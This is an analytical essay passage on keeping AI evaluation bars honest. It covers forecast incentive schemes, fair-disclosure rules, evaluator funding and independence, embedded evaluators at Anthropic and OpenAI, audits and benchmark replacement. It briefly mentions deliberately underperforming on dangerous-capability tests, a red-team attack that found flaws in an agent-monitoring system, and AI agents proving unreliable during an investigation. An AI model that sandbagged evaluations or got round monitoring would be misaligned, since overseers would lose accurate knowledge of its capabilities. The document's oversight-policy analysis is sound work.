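To compare a model with a rival, the evaluator can register a rule for choosing the rival instead of naming one, such as "the highest-scoring model on public sale 14 days before release, with the same number of attempts". For a human baseline, it can register who takes part, what they earn and which reference materials they may use. None of this helps if the developer writes the registration and chooses an easy bar, so the writer's independence matters as much as the registration date.

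### Paying for an honest forecast

Sometimes only the evaluated party knows enough to set a sensible bar. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, analysed a bonus scheme that makes honesty profitable in this situation. Suppose a factory starts with a target of 80. It earns 0.6 for every unit it forecasts above 80, gains 0.3 for every unit by which it beats its own forecast, and loses 0.9 for every unit by which it falls short. If it can deliver 100, it earns:

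| Forecast | For the forecast | For beating or missing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 110 | 18 | −9 | 9 |

Raising the forecast by one unit always earns the factory 0.6. If it can meet the higher forecast, it loses the 0.3 it would have earned for beating the lower one, so it is 0.3 better off. If it can't, it pays a 0.9 penalty and is 0.3 worse off. The scheme works whenever the reward for forecasting lies between the reward for beating the forecast and the penalty for missing it.

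A factory that is unsure what it can deliver has to weigh the two cases. If F is the chance of falling short, one more unit of forecast is worth

0.6 − 0.3 × (1 − F) − 0.9 × F = 0.3 − 0.6 × F

This reaches zero when F is 50%, so the factory does best to forecast its median result. If the penalty were 1.5 instead of 0.9, the factory would do best with a more cautious forecast, at F = 25%. A walk-down works when beating a forecast earns a reward and lowering it loses little, but here the factory loses more by lowering its forecast than it earns by beating it.

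The scheme fails if today's forecast becomes tomorrow's starting target, because the ratchet effect returns. Suppose the factory can deliver 100 in each of two years and forecasts honestly in the second, when it has no future left to protect:

| First-year forecast | First-year bonus | Second-year starting target | Second-year bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 80 | 12 | 18 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 | 6 | 15 |
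| 100 | 12 | 100 | 0 | 12 |

The most honest first-year forecast now earns the least. Moving the target more slowly reduces the damage only slightly. If the scheme runs indefinitely and the factory values a reward next year at 90% of one today, the factory does best by forecasting honestly only when the target moves less than about 11% of the way towards the forecast each year.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, introduced a similar scheme in 2004 for the companies that run local electricity networks. These companies benefit from forecasting high costs, because Ofgem uses the forecasts to decide how much they may charge customers. Ofgem set its own estimate of each company's costs at 100 and offered terms that depended on the company's forecast:

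| Company's forecast | Spending allowance | Fixed payment | Share of savings or overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | +2.5 | 40% |
| 140 | 115 | −2.4 | 20% |

Honesty was the better choice whether a company needed 100 or 140. A company that needed 100 would earn 2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.5 by admitting it and only 0.6 by claiming to need 140. One that needed 140 would lose 7.4 by admitting it and 11.5 by claiming to need 100.

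But the terms depended on Ofgem's estimate, which drew partly on the companies' own cost information. If padded figures raised the estimate by 10%, a company that needed 100 could forecast 110 and earn about 9 instead of 4.5. Ofgem dropped the scheme from the price controls that began in 2021, after concerns about its complexity and doubts that it had improved the forecasts. Nobody knows what the companies would have forecast without the scheme, so Ofgem's decision doesn't prove that it failed.

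For AI, the starting target would have to come from something the developer can't influence much, such as a trend that outsiders fit to many companies' models. The payments would also have to outweigh what the developer gains elsewhere from a low forecast, and a modest bonus won't be enough if beating the forecast adds billions to the developer's market value. The scheme is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that wants a low score can forecast 60, test the model badly, and get 60.

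### Making companies tell everyone at once

The American rule on fair disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, lets companies guide forecasts down, but not in private. It applies when a listed company's senior officials, or staff who regularly talk to investors, give important non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate, or promptly, generally within a day, if it is accidental. The rule exempts conversations with people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

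Early studies suggest that the rule changed how companies gave guidance. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies made more voluntary public statements about future earnings and found no sign that analysts' forecasts became less accurate. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that analysts' reports moved share prices 28% less than before the rule, as one would expect if analysts had lost some of their private information.

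The rule did not end the walk-down. In Jensen and colleagues' data, which begin in 2002, about half of the forecasts that started too high still ended too low. But investors can discount public guidance more easily, because they can see it and learn how a company usually slants it.

The rule now covers some AI developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Anthropic, which are all listed in the United States. It generally doesn't apply to companies without publicly registered securities, or to most foreign companies with American listings.

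Even at Anthropic, the rule covers only what the company tells the market. A developer can still phone a testing organisation and predict a weak score, particularly if the testers have signed a confidentiality agreement. An equivalent rule for AI testing could require both sides to log any prediction about a result and publish the log with the score. This requirement should not cover technical help, since testers often need a developer's advice to get a model's best performance, and developers might stop giving it if they feared publicity.

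### Who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator can hold a bar steady only if it can risk annoying the developer. Feng and McVay found that bank analysts gave more weight to a company's guidance when their employers hoped to win its business. AI evaluators also often depend on developers, for access to unreleased models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard: evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluations need funding, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Even $200 million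 a year would be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, but the people who manage the Anthropic account may care about that money a great deal.

METR refuses cash from developers but says on its website that they have given it free access to their models and tokens, the units in which they sell AI use. It relies on donations for much of its remaining support. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

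Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that the free tokens are worth millions of dollars, that about 35 employees can't keep watch on a company of thousands, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they assess. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

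The most serious of these objections is that Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has still criticised Anthropic in its reviews of the company's risk reports, though a verdict that stopped a valuable release would be a harder test of its independence.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements.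 These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the pool. AI would also be harder to audit this way, because few organisations have the expertise and developers will want to vet anyone who sees their secrets. Still, if all large developers had to pay into a shared fund, auditors would not have to fear that a harsh report would lose them the next contract.

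### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, and see systems and records that outsiders normally can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to nuclear power, banking and food production, where on-site inspection is routine. In the first AI trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

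Access fell well short during a second visit. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

An embedded evaluator could detect influence on the bar that outsiders cannot see. It could compare a developer's private test scores with its public predictions, count the tests left out of the announcement, and check whether a threshold changed after a bad result. This requires access to those records and permission to publish the findings.

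Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation in September 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four partners, including METR. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ:

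| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Agreed areas, for four months | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |

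Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can report whether redactions affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. A developer knows most about its next model while that model is still internal, which is also when it tells the public what to expect. If Transluce found that a private score contradicted a public forecast, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted copy of the findings, but not the public.

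Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. One limit, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This is a useful safeguard because readers can then at least ask why OpenAI refused.

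The bar for OpenAI's own programme is disputed. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

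Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise and instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord that several developers signed in September. The pilot plausibly meets that accord, though it clearly falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI may have changed its standard, or it may just be starting small. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027, which should help show which explanation is right.

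Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right of redaction that leaves the evaluator in control of the text. They want the most serious unresolved problems to go to the board and eventually to a government body. They acknowledge that evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident and that helping them takes staff time. Working alongside a company's employees for months could also make evaluators more sympathetic to it, so rotating them would be sensible, although each new team would have to learn the systems.

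### Audits and deadlines

Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The first audits will take place in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its published framework or quietly reinterprets it.

But this audit checks compliance, and the developer still writes much of what it must comply with, so a developer that promises little will pass more easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

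Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, so the companies will pick their auditors before those standards are settled. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor, so the contracts will matter more than the date. They should at least state what the auditor can see, what it can publish, and whether the company can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

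Anthropic is also due to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. The proposal could address the problem Anthropic acknowledged when it hired Accenture, but a developer would still be helping to design the system that will judge it.

### Replacing a bar that has gone out of date

A bar that nobody can move may soon be useless, because AI improves so quickly. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this by treating a test score as

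score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

The bias includes the effect of leaked questions. Validity is high when many questions are near the limit of what the best models can do, and it falls as models improve and the questions become too easy for them. Suppose a model's true ability is 3 points below the pass mark and noise typically shifts its score by 2 points. It will pass by luck about 7% of the time. If validity halves, the noise doubles to 4 points and the chance of passing rises to about 23%, even though the pass mark hasn't changed.

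Replacement questions also get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang argue that private test makers will invest too little, because they bear the cost while everyone benefits from better measurement. They propose a protected pool of questions that evaluators keep refreshing, under public rules for writing, scoring and retiring them. Publishing the rules makes a test more trustworthy, but the questions need protection because publishing them makes the test easier to game.

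Secrecy doesn't guarantee a good test, however. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Withholding the tests' contents and scoring weights brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few, where the hidden questions rewarded the wrong abilities. The simulation relies on many simplifying assumptions, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses, but it is still a good reason to check that a secret test measures something people need.

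So evaluators will have to revise their bars, and the aim should be to stop the evaluated party from controlling when and how. A workable rule would have four parts:

1. The evaluator announces in advance what will trigger a revision, such as three developers' models scoring above 90% on the test.
2. Someone with no stake in the next result approves the change and publishes the reason for it.
3. The evaluator runs the old and new tests on the same models and publishes both sets of scores.
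4. A looser bar applies only to models that nobody has yet tested, while a stricter one can apply immediately if safety requires it.

The third part shows whether the bar has moved. Suppose the old pass mark was 85, and models that score about 85 on the old test score about 55 on the new one. A new pass mark of 55 keeps the standard roughly where it was, 45 loosens it, and 65 tightens it. The evaluator has to make this comparison before the old test saturates, because once every model scores 98 or 99, nobody can tell which score on the new test corresponds to 85 on the old one.

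The fourth part deliberately treats the two directions differently. A developer that discovers a real flaw in a threshold may have to keep that threshold for one more model, and possibly pay for safeguards it doesn't need, but the delay removes most of the benefit of discovering a flaw just after a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed this part of the rule when it judged Astra by the old definition of "Critical" while rewriting its framework.
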